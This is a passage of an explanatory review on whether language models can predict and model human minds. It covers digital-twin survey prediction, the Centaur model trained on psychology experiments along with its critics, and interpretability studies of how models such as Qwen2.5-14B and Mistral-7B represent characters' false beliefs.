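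They also trained a much simpler method, gradient-boosted decision trees, which predicts an answer through a long series of splits, such as whether the person is over 40 or attends church. It matched 72.6% of answers, about the same as Opus 5.5 when it was given the most information. Unlike Opus 5.5, the trees had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. Even so, the result shows that a system can predict people this well without anything we would call a model of their minds.

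On the economic games, the trained Qwen model had a lower error than any of the untrained twins, but it did this by predicting the same choices for nearly everyone. Peng and colleagues tested two models with other kinds of training: GPT-4.1 trained on the Twin-2K-500 answers, and Centaur, which was trained on laboratory choices. Neither did better overall than ordinary GPT-4.1.

### Averages, individuals and minds

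Predicting averages accurately is weak evidence that a model represents individual minds, because a forecaster can do it by guessing the same number for everyone. Predicting treatment effects is somewhat better evidence, because it requires predicting how responses would change if people read or heard something different. But a forecaster could still rely on generalisations about messages, such as that people trust doctors more than politicians. GPT-4 might instead have a fairly good causal model of how a typical person reacts but be unable to adjust it to particular people. A person who understands human psychology well would have the same limitation when predicting strangers. The forecasts alone don't show which explanation is right.

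The models' mistakes are more informative. The twins' answers varied too little, as we would expect from a model that relies on frequencies. The twins also overestimated what people know, as we would expect from a model that assumes everyone has the information it has. The overly neat opinions and the missing attraction effect fit a model that applies a tidy theory of the mind. Models may well do all three to some extent. However, later training could produce some of the same errors by rewarding correct and reasonable answers. This could make a model less able to answer as an ignorant person would, even when it represents that person's ignorance.

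### Whether people are just hard to predict

Defenders of digital twins can reply that nobody could predict these individuals well, and Peng and colleagues provide some support for this. They trained decision trees separately on each outcome, using the same information about people that the twins had. Even when trained on 650 participants' answers to the question, the trees had an average correlation below 0.29. The twins, which weren't given anyone's answers to the new questions, did as well as trees trained on about 180 participants' answers. So the 500 earlier answers seem to contain fairly little information about how someone will react to a new article or job advert, and GPT-4.1 extracted a good part of it.

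People's inconsistency explains less. When someone's answer partly depends on her mood that day, even a perfect account of her lasting opinions won't predict it exactly. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the answers' reliability, which is how strongly they correlate with the same people's answers on another occasion. Suppose the reliability of the new outcomes were only 0.5. The twins' correlation would rise from 0.20 to:

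0.20 / √0.5 ≈ 0.28

That is still low, so most of what the twins missed must be something lasting about the people, if the reliability was at least that high.

A fairer test would compare the twins' predictions of each participant's answers with those of a friend, a spouse, or a stranger who had read the interview. If these people did no better than the twins, a low correlation would be weak evidence about whether a model understands minds, because we don't doubt that spouses have a theory of mind. If they did much better with the same information, the twins would be missing something that people can grasp.

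The difficulty of predicting individuals also doesn't excuse errors that all go in the same direction. A friend might not know which hidden fees Ella has heard of, but wouldn't expect her to have heard of them all.

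## Centaur, a model trained on laboratory choices

Centaur is a language model trained on psychology experiments. It predicts a participant's next choice from what she has done so far, whereas a digital twin predicts someone's answers from what she has said about herself. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, a single theory covering memory, learning, decision-making and the rest of human thought. Some psychologists think it leads away from such a theory. The dispute is partly about how much we can learn about a mind by predicting what it will do.

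### Building Centaur

Binz and colleagues built a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. Participants chose between slot machines with unknown payouts, memorised lists, learned to sort objects into categories or planned several steps ahead. The team wrote out each person's session as text. In one experiment, people decided which trees to plant in two gardens. A line of the transcript might record that a participant saw a tree with a leafiness of 4 and a branchiness of 1, rejected it and earned nothing, and that planting it would have earned her 50 points.

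The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, to predict the choices. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a set of additional weights, 0.15% as many, to produce Centaur. The training counted only errors in predicting choices, not errors in predicting the instructions or the descriptions of trees.

### The score and the main results

The researchers scored Centaur on the probability it assigned to each choice people made. The score is the cross-entropy used in pretraining, averaged over all the choices, so a lower score is better. If a woman chooses between two slot machines three times and picks left, left, right, the score depends on the probability Centaur gave to left on the first choice, left on the second and right on the third.

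| Predictor | Left, first time | Left, second time | Right, third time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Cautious | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.54 |

*Probability given to the choice she made*

The cautious and overconfident predictors each predicted two of her three choices correctly. The overconfident one scores much worse because it was nearly certain about the choice it got wrong.

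Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with Llama and with cognitive models, which are formulas that psychologists have designed for particular kinds of experiment. One formula describes how people revise their estimate of a slot machine's payout after each win or loss. Centaur predicted participants' choices better than these formulas in all but one experiment. Its average score of 0.44 is equivalent to giving each choice the participants made a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models.

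The comparison somewhat favours Centaur because the team fitted each formula's adjustable numbers to everybody at once, whereas psychologists usually fit them to each participant. Centaur could adjust its predictions if a participant's transcript showed impulsive choices, while the formulas made the same predictions for her as for an average person.

The team also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from those in its training data. One was a version of the two-step task with magic carpets. Psych-101, the training data, included the task with spaceships but not this version. In the spaceship version, people choose between two ships and look for treasure on the planet where they land. Each ship usually flies to one planet but sometimes goes to the other. Suppose a ship that rarely visits the red planet takes someone there and she finds treasure. She will take the same ship again if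 she repeats what worked, but the other one if she thinks about where the ships usually go.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

We can compare scores within a row but not between rows, because the experiments offered different numbers of answers. In the third row, guessing would score 1.10 and the cognitive model did little better, so Centaur's lead over Llama is the more informative comparison. A later paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), gives broader evidence that Centaur generalises. It introduces Psych-201, a larger collection with 208,021 participants. On experiments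 outside Centaur's training data, Centaur's predictions improved on Llama's by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

By contrast, ordinary training after pretraining made models worse at predicting people. Models trained to follow instructions did 0.11 standard deviations worse than the same models before that training, and reasoning models did 0.14 worse. This fits the digital twins' tendency to avoid common errors of judgement. Adding a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results to the prompt barely changed how well models predicted that individual.

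One of the 2025 tests used an earlier study in which participants predicted moves in economic games, some made by people and some by an artificial agent with matched statistics. In a participant's place, Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the human moves but only 35% of the agent's, the same pattern real participants had shown. Centaur seems to have picked up people's expectation that others will play in recognisably human ways. It may represent the motives behind the moves or may just have learned which moves are common.

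### Prediction and explanation

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, accept that Centaur predicts well but say it models behaviour without modelling cognition. A theory of memory describes mechanisms by which memories form and fade, and those mechanisms rule out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. Centaur's makers proposed no mechanisms, and Orr and colleagues argue that the same training could have fitted it to data from creatures whose memory worked in both of these ways.

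This is a good reason not to call Centaur a theory, but it doesn't show that Centaur's predictions are empty. The actual model learned from human data and makes definite predictions that experiments can refute. Similarly, biologists rely on AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins, even though it doesn't model how they fold.

*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) denies that Centaur is general. It argues that Centaur does the same task in all 160 experiments, continuing a text, and that its apparent range comes from the people who turned the experiments into text. But a simple objective doesn't imply simple processing, so the argument doesn't settle how Centaur works.

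However, translating a task into text can change it. In a go/no-go task, people must respond quickly to one signal and hold back when they see another. Centaur receives a written description of the signal, which removes much of what makes the task hard. Orr and colleagues point out that nobody had given the written versions to people, so we don't know whether people would behave the same way on them.

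Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that Centaur lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that it recalled far more digits than a person could and gave superhuman reaction times. The digit recall is the more revealing failure because Centaur has the whole list in its prompt, so to answer as a person would, it must allow for what she has forgotten. GPT-4.1 made a similar error when it gave its simulated respondents too much knowledge.

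Centaur's developers concede part of the criticism. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) say that highly predictive models give limited insight into the mechanisms of thought. The 2024 preprint, according to Orr and colleagues, called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition. The published *Nature* paper makes a weaker claim and leaves turning the model into a unified theory to future research.

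The paper also includes an example of how Centaur could help. Participants chose between two products after seeing which of four experts approved of each, knowing that some experts were more reliable than others. The team used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to generate a possible explanation of the choices. Its proposed rule was that people count approvals and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

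The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted much better than the rule. In all of them, the participant had picked the product that had fewer approvals but was approved by a more reliable expert. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two ways of valuing an approval. The first counts every approval as 1, and the second counts the four experts' approvals as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from the most reliable expert to the least.

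Suppose only the best expert approves of product A, while the two least reliable experts approve of B. B leads by 2 to 1 on the number of approvals, but A leads by 1 to 0.375 when approvals are weighted by reliability. Someone who gives 80% of the weight to the reliability score and 20% to the count values A at 1 and B at 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7, so she will tend to choose A. The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur. Binz, Rmus and colleagues later automated the process by having another reasoning model revise the formulas, and their best result scored 71.73.

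This is a good answer to the claim that Centaur leads away from a theory, because it showed researchers where their explanation was failing. Researchers and a reasoning model still had to supply the explanation. The result is also a warning about what a good fit shows, since a formula with two adjustable numbers predicted these choices as well as a network with 70 billion weights. (The formula did have one advantage, which is that the researchers fitted it to each participant.)

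### Similar output and similar brain activity

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) argues that inferring a human-like process from human-like output is a fallacy. An aeroplane and a bird both fly, but a theory of flapping wings doesn't explain the aeroplane. Centaur was trained to match people's choices, so we should expect it to match them whether or not it reaches those choices as people do.

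Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur's internal activity could predict human brain activity. They used brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted an equation to some of the scans and tested it on the rest. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's at every layer they examined. In a second comparison, with five people reading sentences, Centaur's improvement over Llama in correlation was only 0.007 and was not reliable at any single layer.

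Better predictions of brain activity don't show that Centaur and the brain work alike. Both receive information about the same options and rewards, and the activity of any system that tracks these might correlate with a participant's brain activity. Da Pelo and colleagues tested this possibility with other language models, which had no special training on the two-step task but could look up a description of its structure. Some predicted people's choices almost as accurately as Centaur, and models without Centaur's training also matched brain activity well. This evidence comes from only one task, but Binz and colleagues based their main brain comparison on that task.

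Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, found that even Centaur's accuracy doesn't require a model of its size. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101. With enough trainable weights added, a model with 0.6 billion weights matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. Doing well on that test therefore requires little knowledge about people beyond what such a small model contains. Size mattered much more on 18 unfamiliar experiments, where only three of the 14 models beat the best ordinary model that Oh and Gobet tested. Success in new experiments is therefore better evidence of general knowledge about people.

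### Removing the instructions

Another criticism is that Centaur largely continues the pattern of a participant's earlier choices and makes little use of the experiment itself. If someone has pressed J three times in a row, Centaur might give J a high probability whatever the buttons do. Xie and Zhu reported in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur could beat cognitive models even when the prompt contained no task.

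Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They first removed the instructions, and Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four. When they removed everything except the choices, it beat the cognitive models on two. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, it again beat the cognitive models on all four, although obeying the order would have made its predictions poor. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions.

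The choices-only result is good evidence that Centaur can exploit habits such as repeating or alternating. The other two results are weaker evidence of a shortcut. In the garden experiment, the transcript describes each tree and what it would have earned, so an intelligent reader could work out the task without instructions. The result with the order to answer J is also ambiguous. Centaur was trained to predict participants' choices, and the transcript showed a participant who wasn't following the order, so even a reader who understood the order perfectly might sensibly ignore it. Centaur also did reliably better with the full prompt than with any altered version, so it was using at least some of what Liu and Ding removed.

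Oh and Gobet ran a wider test on 27 experiments, using eight of their own models instead of the original Centaur. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained after they removed information:

retention = (guessing score − score with information removed) / (guessing score − score with full prompt)

Guessing between two options scores 0.69. If a model scores 0.50 with the full prompt and 0.60 after the removal, it has kept about half its advantage over guessing. A negative share means it now does worse than guessing.

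| What the prompt contained | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices, with vague placeholders for what people saw and the results | −0.12 |
| Choices and a minimal statement of the options | −0.26 |

The models' predictions depended little on the instructions but heavily on what participants saw and what happened after each choice. Past choices alone were enough for prediction in some experiments, including two that Xie and Zhu had studied, but not on average. The order of events also affected the predictions in a sensible way. Shuffling the earlier judgements barely changed them when people had judged unrelated sets of objects, but shuffling did change them when each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer.

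The negative figures may exaggerate how much the models depend on the missing information. The models were trained on complete transcripts, so unfamiliar prompts full of phrases like "some points" might themselves make the predictions worse. Training a new model on choices alone would show more clearly how well a model can predict from the pattern of choices. Still, the results make it unlikely that models of this kind succeed mainly by continuing a pattern.

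### Running Centaur without a participant

In most of these tests, Centaur predicts one choice, is given the person's actual choice, and then predicts the next. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can make a poor model look good. For example, someone might choose the left slot machine 55 times, notice that the right one now pays better, and choose it 45 times. A predictor that always repeats her last choice is correct on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if it has to play the game itself, it will keep repeating its own first choice and never switch to the machine that pays better.

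Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a game like this, in which the machines swapped payouts halfway through. Centaur had predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when the models made their own choices, Centaur adapted less than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. This may be because Centaur treats its own earlier choices as evidence about the participant. If it happens to choose the left machine many times, the transcript looks like a stubborn person's, and that person would probably choose the left machine again.

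The evidence from another slot-machine game is mixed. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have more chances to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in this game and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't adjust to the number of choices left as people do, and that it improved less than people over the six choices. Centaur could earn a similar total while making different choices along the way, but the two teams' findings about exploration are harder to reconcile. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

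Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who was not involved in the study, praised Centaur in the New York Times report *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All* as the first model to do all these kinds of task just as a human participant would. That seems too generous, because predicting a participant's next choice and behaving like a participant turned out to be different abilities.

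### Programmers reading code

Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, tested Centaur on how programmers understand code, a very different task from choosing between slot machines. They used nine published studies in which programmers read short pieces of code and did tasks such as predicting the output or rating readability. Centaur's average score was 1.63 and Llama's was 1.85, where lower is better. Centaur was reliably better in seven studies, no different in one and slightly worse in another.

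The team then removed different kinds of information from the prompt to see where Centaur's advantage came from. Its lead over Llama was 0.17 standard deviations with the full prompt and 0.43 without the programmers' earlier answers, so Llama depended on those answers more than Centaur did. The lead shrank to about 0.13 without the code or the task description. These results count against the idea that Centaur succeeds just by continuing a sequence of choices.

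But Centaur's lead also grew sharply when the prompt contained no useful information. Many of the studies called for one-character answers, which were common in Centaur's training data, so part of its advantage probably came from familiarity with the format. Llama also made better use of the code than Centaur did in the three studies of patterns that commonly mislead programmers, where a grasp of how people misread code should have helped Centaur most.

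### What a good fit to choices establishes

Centaur's scores show that it has information about how people choose, and its success with new experiments shows that some of this information is general. On an ability-based account, that might count as a limited understanding of human decisions. But these results are weak evidence that Centaur has a causal model of a mind. In most of these experiments, a participant's beliefs depend on feedback that is in the transcript, so a model could predict the next choice directly from the feedback as well as it could by first working out what the participant believed. Similarly, while Ann's tea stayed where she had left it, nobody could tell whether an observer was tracking her beliefs.

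Psych-101 also doesn't track participants across experiments, so researchers can't use it to test whether a model can apply what it learned about a person's caution in one task to the next. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a smaller model trained to predict individuals' behavior across tasks.

A change to the slot-machine game would test for beliefs more directly. Suppose a participant has learned that the left machine pays best, and the experimenter then swaps the payouts. In one version of the transcript he tells her about the swap, and in the other the transcript mentions it but makes clear that she doesn't know. A model that represents her beliefs should predict that she will switch at once in the first version, and in the second will stay with the left machine until she notices it paying less. Centaur's performance with the digits is a reason to doubt that it would pass the second version,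 since it used information that a person would not have had in mind.

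## Evidence from inside the networks

Even if Centaur passed the test with the swapped payouts, it might do so by using one rule for participants who have heard the news and another for those who haven't, without representing what anyone believes. Researchers who have a network's weights can look directly for a representation of beliefs.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. If a prompt tells a story and then asks where Alice would look for a truck, heads can bring the name of a street from the story to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model with 14 billion weights, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads.

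### Reading a belief from the activity

One method is to train a classifier to detect a property of a text from the network's activity. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the activity by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. If the total is positive, it labels the property as present. Suppose a head's output had only two numbers, the weights were 2 and −1, and the constant was −1. An output of 1.5 and 0.5 would give a total of 1.5, so the classifier would label the property as present. An output of 0.5 and 1 would give −1, so it would label the property as absent. Researchers set the weights using texts they have labelled, then test the classifier on new ones.

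Zhu, Zhang and Wang did this with Mistral-7B in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Each version of the story ends with a statement about what the pitcher contains.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
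| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | Oat milk | No | Yes |

A classifier could predict from many of the heads whether the statement was true. Its predictions of whether Noor believed the statement were no better than chance for most heads, but over 80% accurate for some in the middle layers. It couldn't have reached that accuracy just by detecting the words "does not see", because when Noor misses the swap, she believes one of the statements and not the other. Mistral's activity therefore contained information about Noor's belief as well as about the facts.

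This doesn't show that Mistral used the information. Activity that encodes a story's details will also encode much that follows from them, and a classifier may combine numbers that the network never combines. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a comparison with a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. A classifier could still find jet streams in the model's activity, but we wouldn't say that the model understands them. The paper draws on philosophical accounts that require a representation to play a causal role in the system's behaviour, which is close to the earlier criterion that the system uses an internal representation.

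Zhu and colleagues also tested whether this activity affects the models' answers. They shifted the activity of the most informative heads in the direction that the classifier associated with a character believing something false. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. Random shifts had almost no effect. The share of stories for which Mistral got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%, so the shift didn't just make the model answer as if every character were mistaken. That may be what happened in a second model, DeepSeek-7B, which improved on false beliefs but got worse on true ones, leaving its share with both versions right almost unchanged (37% to 38%).

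### Swapping activity between two prompts

A more precise method is to run the model on two prompts, copy part of the activity from one into the other, and see whether the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. Sahin and colleagues used pairs of stories like these:

- Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane.
- Alice sees a food truck on Juniper Lane. She watches Bob move it to Elm Avenue, then drives away.

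In both stories, Alice would look on Elm Avenue. Suppose the researchers copy one head's output from the first story into the second. If the head carries the street's name, the answer shouldn't change. If it carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, the model's answer should shift towards Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in the second story, even though that answer is wrong for both stories.

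The model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The researchers score the swap by how far it moves the alternative answer relative to the original one:

score = (alternative − original, after the swap) − (alternative − original, before the swap)

If Elm Avenue leads by 3 before the swap and Juniper Lane leads by 1 afterwards, the score is 1 − (−3) = 4. Elm Avenue was about 20 times as probable as Juniper Lane before the swap and is a little over a third as probable afterwards. A score of 2 would have left Elm Avenue ahead by 1, so a head can shift the probabilities without changing which street is more probable.

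Another experiment shows why swapping is more informative than a classifier. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." From one model's activity at the colour words, a classifier could tell perfectly whether a colour belonged to Anna's belief or to reality. But the part of that activity that controlled the answer did not differ in this way. When swapping a part changed the answer about Anna's belief, swapping the same part changed the answer about reality almost as effectively.

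They found that the model instead selected between belief and reality at the end of the question. They copied part of the model's activity from a sentence about someone else's belief, which involved a different object and colour. This made the model give the colour from Anna's belief, and never the colour from the other sentence.

Searching for a part to swap can mislead, because with enough freedom a search can make almost any network seem to follow almost any procedure. Steele and colleagues limited their search to simple linear parts of the network's activity, and also tested removing the part they found without copying anything in its place. In one model, OLMo-2-7B, this removal reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

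### How models track who knows what

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out a sequence of steps that models use to answer questions about simple stories. In one, Bob fills a jar with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. If someone asks what Carla believes the cup contains, the model proceeds roughly as follows:

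1. It labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. With each drink, it stores the labels of the character and the container that go with it.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their labels to find the matching drink, and retrieves the label "second drink".
4. It uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

The researchers call each retrieval a lookback. To test the account, they wrote a second story in which Carla and the cup come first and the drinks are new, so the right answer is tea. They then copied the model's activity at the end of this prompt into the original one. Copying it in the late layers of Meta's Llama-3-70B changed the answer from coffee to tea, as we would expect if the model had already retrieved the word. Copying it in layers 34 to 52 changed the answer from coffee to beer.

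The account predicts beer because the copied activity carried the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer. Beer isn't the correct answer to either question, and it is hard to see how a model that had only associated Carla with coffee could have produced it.

These lookbacks may have little to do with belief, because a system could answer this version by keeping track of who filled what. Belief matters more when the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, since he then knows what is in a cup he didn't fill. Prakash and colleagues found that the model stores information about what Bob can observe at the sentence that mentions it, and retrieves it when processing the question. Copying this information from a story in which one character can see the other's actions changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. They are less sure what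 the model retrieves, partly because stories with only two characters can't distinguish between the possibilities.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues tested whether the mechanism behind correct false-belief answers is specific to beliefs. They compared stories about beliefs with stories about photographs and short Python programs. All three involve a record of how something was, and a change that may or may not affect the record.

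| Task | The old answer is right | The new answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Where would Alice go to find the truck? | She leaves before Bob moves it | She watches Bob move it |
| Where does the photograph show the truck? | The photographer takes it before Bob moves the truck | The photographer takes it afterwards |
| What does list b contain? | It is a separate copy of list a, which the program then changes | It is another name for list a |

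They tested every head in Qwen2.5-14B with pairs of prompts that differed in whether the record was out of date, in the correct answer, or in both. In the belief stories, the heads that responded to whether the record was out of date were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and the heads that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Only five heads did both. When both features changed, each head's score was close to the sum of its scores when they changed separately, with a correlation of 0.98. These results are consistent with the model first detecting whether the record is out of date and then retrieving the answer that fits.

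The same heads mattered in all three tasks. The table shows how strongly the heads' scores correlated between tasks.

| Tasks compared | Detecting that the record is out of date | Retrieving the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and photographs | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Beliefs and Python | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photographs and Python | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Two tasks could depend on the same heads but use them differently. So the researchers calculated the average difference in the outputs of 22 detecting heads between up-to-date and out-of-date records, and added it to the heads' outputs on new prompts. On belief questions, a difference taken from photographs raised the alternative answer by 23.2 logits relative to the correct one, after allowing for the effect of a random change to the outputs. A difference taken from beliefs raised it by 20.9, and one taken from Python by 15.6. Information about photographs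 was as effective as information about beliefs at changing the model's answers about Alice.

The transfer was weaker in other directions. On Python questions, differences taken from beliefs and photographs had less than 40% of the effect of one taken from Python. The mechanism therefore seems to be partly shared and partly specific to each task.

The old location always comes first in the stories, so the heads might be responding to the order of the locations. The researchers checked this with the Python programs, where they could keep the position of the answer fixed. Swapping the outputs of heads they had chosen using the belief stories still changed the model's preference by about as much as before. Order therefore can't fully explain what these heads do, at least in Python.

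Sahin and colleagues also tested how the detecting heads influence the retrieving ones. When they changed the signal about whether Alice's belief was out of date, the retrieving heads shifted their attention from one location to the other. However, this made the model switch locations in only 31% of true-belief stories and 5% of false-belief ones. The researchers suggest that the signal helps determine whether the model uses the stored location or the current one, and that a lookback then retrieves that location.

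Two other studies support parts of this picture. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found a part of the activity in smaller models that controlled answers about hypothetical situations, and used the same part to control answers about beliefs, paintings and the past. Beliefs did not stand out from the other topics. *Mechanist* (2026) traced heads that support reasoning about beliefs in the Pythia models, and found that these heads became important during pretraining as the models' performance improved. They may not be the heads that Sahin and colleagues found, but the result is some evidence for Andreas's claim that learning to predict text can lead a network to represent beliefs.

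### The comparison with the brain

Sahin and colleagues contrast their result with research on the human brain. The right temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, responds more to stories about false beliefs than to similar stories about out-of-date photographs. Many researchers take this as evidence that people have a dedicated mechanism for thinking about minds. Researchers still use this comparison to locate brain areas, as in *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*.

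But besides involving a mind, a false belief conflicts with what we know about the present. In an example from *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, Julia sees an ice cream van set off for the lake but doesn't see it turn towards the town hall. She thinks the van is at the lake now, and we know that it isn't. An old photograph of the van beside a pond creates no such conflict, because it only shows where the van was. The extra brain activity might therefore come from handling two conflicting views of the same situation.

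Some of the human evidence also points to a more general mechanism. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* reports that researchers have linked areas around the temporoparietal junction to both mental and non-mental perspectives. *Systematic Comparison of Brain Imaging Meta-Analyses of ToM with vPT* describes a proposal that part of the left junction responds to differences in perspective generally. Three-year-olds also tend to fail both the false-belief task and its photograph version, which suggests the tasks make some of the same demands.

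The methods also differ. Brain researchers usually subtract activity during photograph stories from activity during belief stories, which removes whatever the two have in common. Sahin and colleagues looked mainly for what the tasks share. A fairer comparison would require looking for heads in Qwen that matter for beliefs but not for photographs, and Sahin and colleagues accept that such heads may exist.

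### Is a general mechanism enough for the concept of belief?

The case against is that beliefs do things photographs don't. Alice's belief, together with her desire for tacos, leads her to Elm Avenue. She will be surprised to find the street empty, and she will give up the belief if Bob phones her. Someone who knew only that beliefs, like photographs, can go out of date would understand very little about what a belief is.

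However, a specific concept can have general parts. The program EQUATION multiplies numbers to predict how far an object falls. Another program might multiply numbers to find the area of a field, but that wouldn't show that EQUATION doesn't represent falling. Similarly, Qwen has to infer from Alice's departure that her information is out of date, and then infer from that information where she will go. Neither inference applies to a photograph, even if the step between them does. According to conceptual-role semantics, the concept of belief depends on the whole pattern of inferences, so sharing one step with other concepts doesn't count against Qwen having it. Understanding belief may even involve seeing what a false belief has in common with an old photograph.

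The second argument is stronger. The result counts against the idea that Qwen has only memorised stories like Sally and Anne's, since the same heads handle Python lists. It also doesn't support the idea that these heads are specialised for belief. But it doesn't show whether Qwen has the rest of the concept of belief, because the stories vary what Alice knows but not what she wants, and the questions test only one consequence of her belief.

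Another experiment by Steele and colleagues gives a reason for doubt. They told a small Qwen model the colour of an object and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. Changing one part of the model's internal activity always changed the colour it reported, but never its answer about who should get the object. Changing a different part always changed that answer, and changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. If models handle beliefs in the same way, they could correctly report what Mary knows about the mouldy chips and still use something else to predict what she does, as GPT-4o seemed to. The experiment didn't involve beliefs, though, and the separation was weaker in another model, Falcon3-3B.

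### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose a way to describe such mixed results. They distinguish three levels of understanding, according to what the network has managed to connect:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they greatly amplified it, Claude said that it was the bridge.
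- **State-of-the-world understanding** keeps track of facts, including facts that change. A network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello represented the state of the board. When researchers altered that representation, it chose moves that were legal on the altered board.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a general procedure. A small network learned to add numbers on a circle of 113, as we add hours on a clock. It first memorised the examples, then developed a method based on rotations that also worked for new sums.

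The lookbacks fit the second level, since the model tracks who has filled or seen what. The mechanism Sahin and colleagues found is closer to the third, because it uses one procedure for trucks, photographs and lists. But that procedure implements a principle about records going out of date. The central principle of a causal model of minds is that people do what they believe will get them what they want, and these experiments didn't test for a mechanism that implements it.

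Beckmann and Queloz also emphasise that good mechanisms coexist with shortcuts. Near the end of a game, the Othello network seemed to rely less on its representation of the board, perhaps because simpler rules work when few squares are left. A single network can therefore understand something in one situation and use a shortcut in another.

This could explain some of the strange failures on altered stories. Claude may have had a working way to track what Adu knew about the flower and still answered from the familiar plot. Swapping activity could test this. If a model fails a story because it misjudges what the character knows, its internal signal about the character should be wrong. If the signal is right but the answer is wrong, something else must have overridden the signal. So far researchers have mostly studied successes. Prakash and colleagues used only stories the model had answered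 correctly, and Sahin and colleagues haven't tried the more varied stories models often fail.

Another limitation is that Sahin and colleagues did most of their work on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. They repeated only part of it on Google's Gemma-2-27B, where they again found detecting heads in earlier layers than retrieving ones. Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks in a model with 405 billion weights, so at least some of these mechanisms aren't confined to medium-sized models. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on the strongest commercial models without access to those models' weights.

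The stories are also very simple, with one change and two possible answers, so it is hard to tell whether the model has a signal for what Alice last saw or just a bias towards the older location. A story in which the truck moves twice, and Alice and Carla each miss a different move, would require the model to keep a separate record of what each of them saw.
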